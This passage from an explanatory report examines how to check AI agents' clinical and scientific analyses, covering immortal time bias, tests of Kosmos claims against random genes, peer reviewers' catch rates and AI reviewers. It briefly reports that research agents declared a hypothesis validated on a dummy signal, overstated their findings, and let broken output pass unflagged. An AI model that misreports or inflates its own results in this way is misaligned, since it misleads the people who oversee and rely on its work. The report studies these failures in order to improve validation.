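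Dwork and colleagues tried this on simulated data with 10,000 records for analysis, 10,000 held out, and 10,000 variables that had nothing to do with the label. An analyst who consulted an ordinary held-out set while choosing variables built a classifier that scored above 60% on that set. With the gatekeeper, the reported score stayed close to the true 50%.

The method needs a lot of patients. The margin in that simulation was four percentage points. On 400 held-out patients, chance alone moves a score by about 2.5 points, so more than one honest question in ten would exceed the margin and use up some of the budget. A margin of ten points would avoid that but let through a model that looks nine points better than it is. The gatekeeper could work for insurance claims on millions of people, but it is close to useless for a cohort of 500 with 58 admissions. Its basic form also handles only averages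 over patients, such as the share of correct predictions, so a concordance or a hazard ratio needs an adapted version.

For most clinical teams, the practical rule is to use the validation cohort only once. A team that wants to run a second test needs new patients, or must at least report both tests and correct the p-values for multiple testing.

### A false benefit that every cohort repeats

Even a perfectly protected test misses some errors, because they come from the method and not from the patients. Suppose 1,000 people have a serious disease, and 200 of them die before month 6. Half of the 800 survivors then start a drug that does nothing, and 20% of each half later die. An agent builds a table with one row per patient and columns for whether the patient ever took the drug and whether the patient died.

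| Method | Group | Patients | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting from the start | Ever treated | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| Counting from the start | Never treated | 600 | 280 | 47% |
| Counting from month 6 | Started the drug | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| Counting from month 6 | Did not start it | 400 | 80 | 20% |

A patient had to survive six months to enter the treated group, so all 200 early deaths fall into the untreated group. Counting deaths from the start therefore makes the useless drug seem to prevent more than half of them. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias, because nobody in the treated group could have died during those first months. Gail pointed out in *Does Cardiac Transplantation Prolong Life?* (1972) that early studies of heart transplants had this problem, because they counted patients who died while waiting for a donor heart as untreated.

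No held-out cohort will reveal this error, and a larger one would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number. A random half of the 1,000 patients would have about 100 early deaths, and the same script would again give a mortality of 20% among the treated and 47% among the never treated. Later patients, or patients at another hospital that starts the drug at month 6, would give the same result. If the disease is more severe at that hospital and 500 of 1,000 patients die in the first six months, mortality rises to 73% among the never treated but stays at 20% among the treated, so the external cohort would appear to confirm the benefit and even suggest a larger one.

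Starting follow-up at month 6 removes the bias, but the result then applies only to patients who survive that long. If patients start the drug at different times, the script can count each patient as untreated until the day they start. A Cox model then compares treated and untreated patients who have been in the study equally long. This requires splitting each patient's follow-up into separate rows for untreated and treated time, the step that went wrong in one of the Moorfields runs.

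Target trial emulation is a more general safeguard. The team writes a plan describing the randomized trial it would have run if it could, including the day each patient would have joined a treatment group, and the analysis follows patients from that day. Agents can help write such plans. *From chat to act*, a review of AI agents in rheumatology, describes TrialGenie, a system of five agents that turns hospital records into emulated trials and has done well in case studies on MIMIC-IV.

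The team can check for this bias without new patients by shuffling who got the drug. They take the 800 people who were alive at month 6, randomly label half of them as treated, and rerun the original script. If the death rates are again 20% in the treated group and 47% in the untreated group, the benefit comes from the method. The shuffle has to include only the survivors. Shuffling all 1,000 patients would spread the early deaths evenly and give a death rate of about 36% in both groups, which would make the real drug's false benefit look convincing.

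Testing a finding on a new cohort also doesn't correct for confounding that both cohorts share. If doctors everywhere prefer drug A for younger patients, who are admitted less often, drug A will appear to prevent admissions at every hospital. Adjusting for age helps reduce this bias.

### Testing Kosmos against random genes

In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) also relied mainly on comparisons with random data to independently test Kosmos, an AI agent that searches the literature, analyzes data and proposes hypotheses. They used public data to rebuild the analysis behind each of three Kosmos claims about radiation, then checked how often randomly chosen genes did as well as the genes Kosmos had chosen.

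The first claim was that cells with high activity in five DNA damage response genes react more strongly to radiation through p53, a protein that can stop damaged cells from dividing. The second was that two genes, OGT and CDO1, each predict how strongly a particular group of other genes responds to radiation in breast cancer cells. The third was that a score based on 12 genes predicts whether prostate cancer returns after radiotherapy and hormone treatment.

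| Claim | Data | Result | Random choices that did as well | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five genes predict the p53 response | 4 cell lines | Correlation −0.40 | 75.6% of 10,000 five-gene sets | False |
| OGT predicts which cells shut a gene group down most | 16 breast cancer cell lines | Correlation 0.23 | 34.1% of 10,000 genes | Not supported |
| CDO1 predicts which cells switch a gene group on most | The same 16 lines | Correlation 0.70 | 0.39% of 10,000 genes | Supported |
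| Twelve genes predict recurrence | 248 patients | Concordance 0.613 | 1.7% of 5,000 twelve-gene sets | Uncertain |

The data could neither support nor refute the p53 claim, so calling it false is too strong. The correlation went in the opposite direction from the claim, but it was based on only four cell lines. Four lines can be ranked in 24 orders, so even a perfect match between the two rankings would have had a two-sided p-value of 0.08. Kosmos's mistake was to present such a result as an interesting discovery.

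The CDO1 result is probably weaker than it looks, because Kosmos proposed the gene after analyzing the same 16 cell lines used to test it. Fewer than one random gene in 250 did as well, which would be strong evidence if Kosmos had named CDO1 before seeing the data. But if it had looked at 100 genes and kept the best, the chance of finding one at least this good would have been about 32%, even if none of the 100 mattered (treating the genes as independent). The paper does not report how many genes Kosmos looked at. Nusrat and Nusrat suggest that Kosmos also drew on the literature on metabolism and stress, in which case it may have considered fewer genes.

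The prostate score has a hazard ratio of 2.46 and a p-value of 0.007, which are good results by the usual standards. In cancer research, though, random genes often produce significant results too, because many genes reflect how fast a tumor is growing. *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* (Venet, Dumont and Detours, 2011) showed this for breast cancer, where over 90% of random sets of more than 100 genes significantly predicted survival. An ordinary p-value compares a score with no information, so comparing the score with random gene sets is a much stricter test.

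The 12 genes had a higher concordance than about 98% of the random sets. Their hazard ratio did not stand out, since 37% of the random sets had one at least as far from 1, and Nusrat and Nusrat called the claim uncertain for that reason. But the hazard ratio is less informative here than concordance. It gives the change in risk for one unit of the score, so if a gene set's score hardly varies, one unit is far larger than the differences between patients, and the ratio can be extreme by chance. Concordance doesn't depend on the units. The score therefore probably contains some information about recurrence, but its concordance of 0.613 is modest, and the score may only be a new way of measuring tumor growth.

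None of these tests used held-out data. Nusrat and Nusrat used the datasets Kosmos had already analyzed, and they note that independent data would have been better. The prostate data also appeared in a 2018 paper that tested a different gene-based predictor, so the language model inside Kosmos may have read about these patients. Comparison with random genes can show that a claim is no better than chance, as it did for OGT, but showing that the 12-gene score works beyond the 248 patients in this cohort requires another group of prostate patients.

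### The Virtual Biotech's lung cancer proposal

*Science* published a paper on the Virtual Biotech, the Stanford system with up to 37,000 agents, in September 2026. Marshall wrote that the system had identified a promising treatment for lung cancer. The treatment is an antibody–drug conjugate, an antibody that carries a chemotherapy drug to cells with the protein B7-H3 on their surface. *The Virtual Biotech* (Zhang, Eckmann and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the agents combined genetic data, single-cell measurements, maps of gene activity in tumors, and clinical data. They found a lot of B7-H3 on connective tissue cells near the tumor, which seem to help the tumor hide from the immune system.

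The evidence that the proposal was good comes from later events. Vazquez (2026), in *Científicos informáticos crean una compañía farmacéutica virtual*, reports that the researchers used only information from before January 2025. In August 2025, a private company independently chose the same strategy, and the US Food and Drug Administration later gave the company's drug breakthrough status, which can speed up a review. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford researchers develop AI scientists for therapeutic discovery* (2026) identifies the company as Merck.

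This is a split by date, with later events held out as the test data. It works only if nobody knew the answer at the cutoff, and in this case the idea was already public. *两款肺癌新靶点抗体偶联药公布积极结果，中国创新药企领跑新赛道* (王, 2026), a September article in the Beijing News, lists the deals. Merck signed an agreement in October 2023 to develop three antibody–drug conjugates with the Japanese company Daiichi Sankyo, one of which targets B7-H3. Two months later, GSK paid $185 million up front for rights to another B7-H3 conjugate. Merck therefore had a stake in such a drug about 15 months before the agents' cutoff, which is hard to reconcile with the account that Merck made the same discovery months after the agents did.

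Research on the protein itself was also available. *Pan cancer associations of B7 H3 CD276 transcriptional expression across human malignancies* (2023) examined almost 94,000 tumor samples to see which patients might benefit from drugs against B7-H3. It also linked high B7-H3 activity to worse survival in lung adenocarcinoma, the most common type of lung cancer, with a hazard ratio of 1.25. An agent that reads the literature well should propose B7-H3, which is useful, but Merck's choice is no evidence that the agents can find a treatment nobody had thought of.

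B7-H3 now looks like a good target for at least one kind of lung cancer. Two B7-H3 conjugates improved survival in large trials of small-cell lung cancer that had returned after treatment. In one trial, median survival was 18.5 months, compared with 10.3 months in the control group. One of these drugs is the conjugate that GSK licensed in 2023, so the trial supports the people who developed it. The trial did not test the agents' explanation about connective tissue cells, which is the more original part of their proposal. On the website for Stanford's *The Virtual Biotech*, the project's developers describe their analyses as hypotheses "that require further testing and validation", which is more cautious than most of the press coverage.

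The agents' largest analysis would be easier to validate. Across 55,984 clinical trials, they found that drugs aimed at genes active in only certain types of cell were 40% more likely to move from phase 1 to phase 2 and 48% more likely to reach the market, and had 32% lower rates of side effects. A team could fix the definition of a cell-specific gene using older trials and test it on newer ones. It would have to hold out whole targets rather than single trials, because many trials test drugs against the same target. If trials of B7-H3 drugs appeared in both sets, for example, the sets would not be independent, just as they would not be if a patient's two eyes were split between them.

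The Stanford group has run a more demanding test on an earlier system, the Virtual Lab. Its agents designed 92 nanobodies (small antibody fragments) against variants of the coronavirus, and scientists at the research organization Biohub then tested them in a laboratory. According to The Stanford Daily, two bound well to both the newer variants and the original virus. Nobody had made these molecules before, so the agents could not have had access to the results.

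A clinical finding gets the same protection only if the test patients' outcomes happen after the team has finalized the script. An agent can't shorten the wait for those outcomes. For drug A, the team would have to follow about 3,300 new patients for more than three years each.

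## What expert reviewers catch and miss

Few teams will wait more than three years for new patients before they publish. Until results from new patients are available, readers depend on the study's reviewers. Clinicians and statisticians on the team can review the study before submission, and the journal's peer reviewers do so afterwards.

### What a reviewer can see

A peer reviewer usually receives the paper and its results tables. A colleague on the team can also open the code and the run log, which records the agent's commands and their output. This table lists six errors and where a reviewer could find each one.

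| Error | Paper | Results tables | Code | Run log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong citation | Yes, if the reviewer opens the cited source | No | No | Partly, because it shows which source the agent opened |
| Wrong cohort boundary | No | Rarely, if a patient count looks odd | Yes | Yes, if the script prints the counts at each limit |
| Wrong model formula | Rarely | Only if a table lists every variable in the model | Yes | Yes, if it includes the model's full output |
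| Unreported analyses | No | No | Only if the abandoned scripts are still there | Yes |
| Leakage | Rarely, if the methods section gives the order of steps | Rarely, if a score looks too good | Yes, if the mistake is in preparing the data | Yes, if the agent opened the test file |
| Overstated conclusion | Yes | Yes, by comparison with the abstract | No | No |

A reviewer can find a wrong citation without seeing any code, but many don't check. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Detecting Citation Quotation Errors in Biomedical Literature* (Sarol, Schneider and Kilicoglu) cites an estimate that 25% of citations in medical journals are inaccurate and notes that peer review overlooks the problem.

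Errors in the cohort or the model are much harder for reviewers to see. According to *Statistical reviewing for medical journals*, researchers' growing use of survival analysis and multiple regression led to new problems, many of which can't be detected in a published paper. In the Moorfields test, for example, the agent wrongly included the number of injections in a Cox model. A reader would see the extra variable if the paper reported the whole model, but not if it reported only the hazard ratio for starting vision.

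According to *(Errors in statistical tests)3*, a comment on misprinted statistics, peer reviewers seldom have the data or the software code, and wouldn't realistically have time to check them. In its example, a paper misreports a relative risk of 1.07 as 1.70. Reviewers might catch that error in the main result, but a typical study reports dozens of estimates, and a later policy analysis could use any of them.

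The final script usually contains only the reported analysis, so even a reviewer who reads every line of the code won't learn whether the agent also tried 99 others.

### Errors planted in papers

Researchers can measure a reviewer's catch rate by planting errors in a paper and counting how many the reviewer finds. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) did this with 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal. They sent each reviewer the same three papers over the course of the study, each with nine major and five minor errors in its methods. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*.

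The reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They caught 29% to 33% of the nine in each paper, so a typical reviewer missed about six. Reviewers varied a lot. The standard deviation on the first paper was 1.9, so it was not unusual to find only one major error, or four. AI models found far more than the reviewers had when Ruslan Rust and colleagues repeated the test in 2026, according to the Russian science magazine N + 1.

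Reviewers found biased randomization more often than any other error. With this flaw, doctors may be able to predict which treatment the next patient will get and steer healthier patients toward one of the treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting the paper mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers. Schroter and colleagues warn editors in particular not to rely on reviewers to catch errors about the context of a study.

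Training helped reviewers a little, but only briefly. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), the first report on the same trial, Schroter and colleagues compared untrained reviewers with reviewers who had attended a workshop or used a self-taught package. Afterward, the two trained groups found an average of 3.14 and 2.96 major errors, compared with 2.13 in the untrained group. Six months later, the benefit was no longer apparent. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, examined ten studies of reviewer training and related measures and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

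Adding reviewers helps less than one would expect from the average catch rate. If each of three reviewers independently had a 30% chance of finding any given error, together they would find 66% of the errors (1 − 0.7³). But some errors are much easier to notice than others. Suppose three of the nine errors are easy, with a 70% chance that any one reviewer finds them, and the other six are hard, with a 10% chance. The average is still 30%, but three reviewers would find only 51% of the errors. All three would miss any given hard error 73% of the time.

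An earlier BMJ experiment gave similar results. The journal put eight errors into a paper it was about to publish and sent it to 420 reviewers. Of the 221 who replied, half found two errors or fewer, 16% found none, and nobody found more than five.

These counts may understate what the reviewers could do. According to a letter one reviewer later wrote to Times Higher Education, the reviewer had told the journal that the paper had several fatal flaws, listed three, and offered to go through the rest if asked. That would have counted as a low catch rate in the experiment, though the review would have kept the paper out of the journal. One fatal flaw is enough for an editor to reject a paper, but a team that wants to correct its analysis needs the whole list, because fixing three errors out of eight still leaves a wrong result.

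Early stopping can't explain the worst results, though. In another test, reviewers read an invented manuscript with deliberate errors. According to *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*, 68% of them did not realize that its results failed to support its conclusions, which they could have seen without any code.

NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* mentions that 260 readers of a published trial report missed 95% of its 39 internal discrepancies, so the average reader found about two. Some of the discrepancies were impossible percentages. For example, a figure of 34.2% can't be right for a group of 200 patients, because it would mean 68.4 patients. The calculation is easy, but few readers check percentages unless they already suspect a problem.

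Reviewers are also less critical of results they like. Emerson, Warme and colleagues sent each of 210 reviewers one of two versions of the same trial report, which differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), reports that reviewers found more errors in the version with no difference. They also gave the positive version higher scores for its methods and recommended it for publication more often.

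This is a serious weakness when an agent has tried many analyses and reported a significant one, because reviewers check such findings least carefully.

### Physicians and a misleading AI label

A reviewer may also accept a result because an AI produced it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested for this bias in two experiments with a total of 223 self-reported physicians recruited through Prolific, an online survey platform.

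Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with a fictitious disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were wrong, because the drug had the same effect in both groups. After the last patient, the physicians rated how effective the drug was in each group, from 0 to 100.

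In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the correct rating was 50 for both groups. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect and the correct rating was 0.

| Experiment | Measure | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works (105 physicians) | Share given the drug | 89% | 56% | |
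| | Average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Drug does nothing (118 physicians) | Share given the drug | 78% | 37% | |
| | Average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The label raised physicians' average rating of the drug by 18.5 points in the first experiment and 20.4 in the second, which is 0.70 and 0.69 times the standard deviation of the differences between each physician's ratings. If those differences followed a bell curve, about three in four physicians rated the drug higher for the patients the AI had favored.

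Physicians could see the evidence against the label on the screen. In the second experiment, an average physician treated about 35 of the 60 patients. About 24 of those 35 would have recovered, as would about 18 of the 25 untreated patients, or roughly 70% of each group. One physician might have seen a difference of about ten percentage points by chance. But chance differences would have favored the drug for some physicians and counted against it for others, so they can't explain average ratings of 47 and 68.

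Only the gap between the two groups is evidence of the label's influence. Both groups' ratings were far too high in the second experiment, but even without an AI, people often believe a useless treatment works when most patients get better anyway. The experiments also had no group that received the same labels from a human colleague, so they don't show that physicians trust an AI more than they would trust a person.

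The physicians' choices made the label harder to disprove. They gave the drug to fewer of the "less sensitive" patients, so they had fewer chances to see it work in that group. In both experiments, physicians who treated more of these patients also rated the drug higher for them. Asking physicians about their attitudes would not have identified the most vulnerable ones, because in the first experiment neither a positive attitude to AI nor a belief that this AI was reliable had a significant effect on how often they gave the drug.

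Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the task was artificial. The physicians had no medical history, and nobody told them whether the AI had passed any tests. They may well have assumed it had, and following a well-tested classification is usually sensible. Someone reviewing a study has more information and time than these physicians did, but also far more output to check.

Expertise offers some protection against misleading AI explanations. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes a *Nature Medicine* study in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care doctors, used an AI tool that explained its reasoning about skin conditions in plain language. The tool's wrong explanations were much less persuasive to people with clinical training, though they still had some effect. If the same holds for research, reviewers should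 be harder to mislead within their own specialty, as a statistician would be with a Cox model or a clinician with claims about the disease.

### When errors become rare

Agents make fewer mistakes each year, which may make reviewers worse at finding the ones that remain. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures of objects. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. People who seldom find anything tend to stop searching sooner, and they need stronger evidence before they report a find.

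The effect also occurs among experts at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Cancer was rare in that setting, and the radiologists missed 30% of the 50 cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12% of the cancers.

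Suppose that reviewers of agents' analyses behave like the people looking for tools, and that they review 1,000 analyses. If 500 contain an error, reviewers miss 7% of them, and 35 faulty analyses get through. If agents improve until only ten contain an error, reviewers miss 30%, and three get through. Faulty analyses are then 50 times rarer before review, but only about 12 times rarer after it. The reviewers also have to read 1,000 analyses to catch seven faulty ones.

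Automation bias could let more errors through review even as AI agents improve. A reviewer who has approved dozens of sound analyses has good reason to trust the next one, but may trust it too much. Suppose agents make 20 errors in 1,000 analyses and reviewers catch 60% of them, so eight get through. If the agents' errors fall to ten but growing trust cuts the catch rate to 10%, nine get through. The total rises because the share of errors that reviewers miss more than doubles, from 40% to 90%, while the number of errors only halves.

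The two problems look different in practice. In the study of drugs A and B, a reviewer who rarely finds errors might skim past the line of code that turns blank cells into "no admission". A reviewer with automation bias might notice that a quarter of the patients on drug A had no later visits, then accept the agent's comment that they stayed healthy. The labels in the physician experiments were uninformative for all 60 patients, so rarity can't explain the results, and people can believe an agent that doesn't have a good record.

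The visual search results are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size, because looking at a picture takes seconds, while a code reviewer can work through a list of comparisons that forces them to look at each step. When real errors are rare, planting some can help by giving reviewers something to find. To counter automation bias, reviewers can write down the result they expect before opening the agent's output. Vinas and colleagues always showed physicians the AI's label first, but they mention asking for an initial opinion as an alternative design.

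### An AI-written paper that passed review

In 2025, an AI-written machine-learning paper passed review by both people and AI models. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) describe setting up six agents to take a project from idea to paper and trying them on four ideas. Three attempts failed, and the fourth produced this paper. It tested whether a program can detect jailbreaks (prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety rules) by measuring how much the model's repeated answers differ in meaning, and it reported that the method often fails.

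The paper went to Agents4Science, an experimental conference that required each paper's first author to be an AI system and accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions. Three AI reviewers scored it 4, 6 and 4, and a human reviewer gave it a 4. A 6 meant strong acceptance, but Trehan and Chopra describe the overall decision as mostly borderline. It also passed a code audit by the organizers.

The reviewers mainly criticized the paper's narrow scope, noting that it tested one version of the method on few model families and compared it with simple alternatives. Anyone could make these criticisms from the paper alone. The AI reviewer that gave the paper a 6 found no significant weaknesses.

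Trehan and Chopra knew about problems that a reader of the final paper could not see. At one stage the experiment produced degenerate output, meaning results too broken to analyze, and no agent flagged it until a person stepped in. The agents also described the work as the first comprehensive assessment of the method, although it had only a single implementation and limited data. A person working with Claude Code edited the paper in two rounds, partly to tone down such claims.

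The agents had the same habit in the failed attempts. In one, an agent declared its hypothesis validated even though the model had learned only from a dummy signal. Trehan and Chopra traced this to the agents reading summaries from earlier steps without examining the raw logs. A human reviewer who reads only the summary can make the same mistake.

The paper's acceptance doesn't prove that the reviewers missed a serious error, because people had already corrected the problems they knew about. The case is better evidence of how much the final paper depended on those corrections. It also involves only one paper, in a field where experiments are easy to rerun. Reviewers at a clinical journal would probably have asked harder questions about the data, but they would have known just as little about the drafts.

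### Faulty trials in clinical guidelines

When reviewers miss an error in a clinical trial, it can affect advice about patients. Jané and Mvududu (2026), in *Detecting errors, fabrication, and misconduct in clinical trials*, describe the first two audits by their initiative, Audit Clinical Evidence. The audits found 139 violations of research integrity, a category that ranges from impossible numbers to minor issues. The flawed trials were cited in 514 articles, 94 systematic reviews and 26 clinical guidelines. These are the initiative's own figures, and the website that published the article did not check them. A guideline can cite a trial without basing a recommendation on it, so the 26 guidelines do not necessarily contain wrong recommendations.

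The first audit covered three trials from 2019 of exercise for depression in patients with heart failure. The papers reported some of the same patient characteristics and results but listed three different ethics approvals, and none cited the others. The main outcome was the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire that gives each patient a whole-number score. Seven of the nine pairs of averages and standard deviations failed a test of whether such scores could have produced them.

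GRIM, the test for averages, takes one division. With 20 patients, the scores add up to a whole number, so the average must be a multiple of 1/20, or 0.05, and cannot be 11.32. (GRIMMER applies similar reasoning to standard deviations.) The treatment effects in these trials were also about three standard deviations, implausibly large for any treatment of depression. Even so, 17 meta-analyses and review articles cited the results.

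The second audit found standard errors mislabeled as standard deviations in the tables of a small trial of resistance training for depression in older adults. A standard deviation describes how much patients differ from each other, while a standard error describes how uncertain an average is. The standard error equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of patients, so with 16 patients it is a quarter as large.

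Suppose the treatment lowers depression scores by 3 points and the standard deviation is 6. Meta-analyses often divide the first number by the second, which gives an effect of 0.5. The standard error would be 6 / 4, or 1.5, and mistaking it for the standard deviation would give an effect of 2.0. Jané and Mvududu found 24 meta-analyses that reported an effect for this trial, and 19 of them inflated it.

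The teams behind those 19 meta-analyses had to take numbers from the trial's tables, so they presumably read the tables more closely than most peer reviewers would. They still made the same mistake, probably because they all relied on the same wrong label. Agreement among experts, like agreement among AI models, can therefore hide a shared error. The auditors could find these problems in the published papers and other public records, so earlier readers could have found them without access to the code.

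### Reviewers with code and enough time

Reviewers in the planted-error experiments had a paper but no code, so their results are a poor guide to how many errors a statistician would catch with the script, the log and a few free days. There are good reasons to expect the statistician to catch more.

The strongest reason to give reviewers the code and the log is that some errors are visible only there. For example, a reviewer who compares the script with the plan line by line has a reasonable chance of noticing that the script uses "less than" where the plan has "at most", while a reviewer who has only the paper has almost no chance.

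Reviewers in the experiments also spent little time on each paper. In the BMJ training trial, they averaged 117 minutes with training and 109 minutes without it, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*. In that time, they had to understand the study, look for errors and write a report. Independently reprogramming a cohort takes far longer, and it forces the second analyst to make every choice built into the first script.

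People have found errors in AI agents' work in the Moorfields test and at Bayer, but neither case shows what share of errors people catch. The Moorfields researchers already had the correct results, so they knew which runs to investigate. At Bayer, nobody knows how many bad queries staff accepted.

The main reason for doubt is that people also miss errors when they have all the information they need to find them. The 260 readers had all 39 discrepancies in front of them in the trial report, and a lack of access to code was not why the reviewers overlooked an unsupported conclusion. A statistician given 1,000 lines of code and no particular task may skim the code and miss errors too. More access and time will probably help most when the reviewer has specific comparisons to make, such as checking each variable in the model against the plan.

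The direct way to measure what reviewers catch is to plant errors in agent-written clinical analyses and randomly assign statisticians to review either the paper alone or the paper with the plan, code and log. The errors could include a blank that the script reads as zero, a wrong boundary and an extra variable. Some of the analyses should be sound so that the false alarm rate can be measured too. Otherwise, a reviewer who objects to everything would get a perfect score.

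Such a test can be fairly small. It needs about 93 planted errors per group, counted once for each reviewer, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 30% and 50%. If each statistician reviews five errors, that is 19 people per group. The real number would be somewhat higher, because some reviewers are more careful than others, so results from the same person tend to be similar.

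## Using AI models to review a study

AI models have now taken the BMJ's planted-error test as well. Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California led the study, which appeared on the preprint server medRxiv in October 2026. The team had 15 language models review the three trial papers that 607 people had once reviewed for the BMJ. A Polish technology site gives the results in GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* The weakest model caught 53% of the planted errors and the best, Claude Opus 5.5, caught 96%, compared with about 27% for people. (The 27% is slightly below the share of major errors that Schroter and colleagues reported, probably because it counts minor errors too.)

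The BMJ experiment was published in 2008, so the models may have read about it during training. To reduce this risk, the team put together a second set of randomized trials published in 2026, with the same 14 types of error. Opus 5.5 caught 99% of the errors in that set, so memory is unlikely to explain its score. N + 1 gives a range of 53% to 99% for all models, which seems to combine the two sets, and lists OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at 94% and GPT-6 Luna at 86%. The models averaged between 1.4 and 16.3 minutes per paper, while the BMJ's reviewers took almost two hours.

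Two other AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, scored the reviews blind against a fixed answer key, so they only had to decide whether a review mentioned each listed error. That is easier than judging how good a review is, but it still leaves borderline cases. If the key lists the error that doctors could predict the next patient's treatment, a reviewer who asks for "more detail on randomization" may or may not deserve the point. Even if a fifth of Opus 5.5's points were undeserved, its catch rate would fall from 96% to 77%, still almost three times the human rate. Anthropic made both judges and the top-scoring model, but favoritism can't explain much of the result, because an OpenAI model scored 94%.

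The comparison with people is less exact because, according to GeekWeek, the human reviewers did not know that the papers contained deliberate errors. The 27% is therefore a fair estimate of what reviewers find in ordinary journal review, but not of what people can find if asked to list every error.

More seriously, N + 1's account of the study doesn't give a false alarm rate, so some of the models may have scored well partly by raising many objections. GeekWeek reports that the models found flaws in papers from renowned journals, and suggests that relying only on human reviewers is becoming dangerous and unethical. That suggestion goes too far unless someone has confirmed that the flaws are real.

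### How quickly AI reviewers improved

In February 2025, Di Girolamo, Meursinge Reynders and Di Girolamo asked three chatbots to fill in the CONSORT checklist, which lists what a trial report should contain, for 50 randomized trial reports submitted to the BMJ. The chatbots were poor at spotting requirements that a report did not meet, though this result is now mainly of historical interest.

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tracks how well AI models detect errors in research that evaluates government policies, using a list of error types and a benchmark of known errors. The first reasoning models found around 30% of the errors. About 18 months later, in February 2026, the best models found about 83%, and in July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. Over the past year, the lowest price at which a model finds half of the errors fell about 90-fold.

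The 99% catch rate applies to papers with one error each. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott also measured precision, the share of flagged errors that are real, but only with an older model, Codex 5.5. A team that wants to use Codex 5.6 Sol, the model with the best catch rate, would still need to measure its precision.

### AI reviews against paid experts

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared whole reviews instead of counting planted errors. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to read faculty members' entire drafts before journal submission and write at least a page and a half of comments. The study covered 134 expert reviews of 124 drafts from many fields. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality, so these reviewers are a much stronger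 group than ordinary journal reviewers.

Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each draft twice, first with the experts' instructions and no tools, and then with a custom prompt and web search. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 compared the AI and human reviews in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times. The human review never won overall. GPT-5.5 saw only the reviews in this comparison. In a later check it also read the draft, and it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*). Three former journal editors each judged ten pairs and chose the AI review in 26 of the 30 cases (Turner, 2026, *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*).

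An AI judge might favor reviews that are long or sound like AI. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026) that King and Worthington tested both explanations. In 44 pairs of similar length, the AI review won every time. When Claude rewrote all 134 expert reviews in its own style without changing their arguments, their average score went from 5.93 to 5.87 out of 10.

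In the study, a model fact-checked the reviews by comparing individual statements with the draft. It marked a statement as wrong only if the draft directly contradicted it. For example, one reviewer complained that a paper had no robustness checks when section 5 contained them. 新智元 reports that 152 of 956 checks on the expert reviews found a mistake (15.9%), compared with 57 of 1,039 on the reviews Claude wrote without web search (5.5%). People reviewed 90 of these verdicts and disagreed with three, all of which had wrongly counted against Claude.

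Someone has to check an AI review before acting on it, because 37% of Claude's reviews contained at least one false statement about the draft, compared with 64% of the experts' reviews. The 5.5% is not a false alarm rate, because a review can describe a Cox model accurately and still be wrong to call it a mistake.

*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) calls the study's methodology flawed. King and Worthington say they did not measure how much the papers improved after revision. Their results are strong evidence that experienced editors find AI reviews more useful, but a review they find useful could still miss an error that reverses a hazard ratio.

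King and Worthington cite two comparisons of AI and human reviews from medical journals in 2026, with opposite results. For 119 articles in BMJ Open, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. For 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors rated reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria, without knowing which reviews came from AI.

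The two studies can both be right, because they measured different things. Human reviewers of the same paper often come from different specialties, which would make their comments more varied even if each review were worse. Neither study measured what share of a paper's errors reviewers catch. For the study of drugs A and B, one correct objection to how the code treats blank cells would be more useful than ten varied comments on the discussion section.

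### How many alarms are right

Suppose a journal has an AI model screen 1,000 papers, 100 of which contain a serious flaw. If the model catches 96% of the flawed papers, as Opus 5.5 did with planted errors, it flags 96 of them. If it also flags 20% of the 900 sound papers, a rate assumed for this example, that adds 180. Of the 276 flagged papers, 96 have a serious flaw, or about one in three.

In general,

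share of alarms that are right = catch rate × share flawed / (catch rate × share flawed + false alarm rate × share sound).

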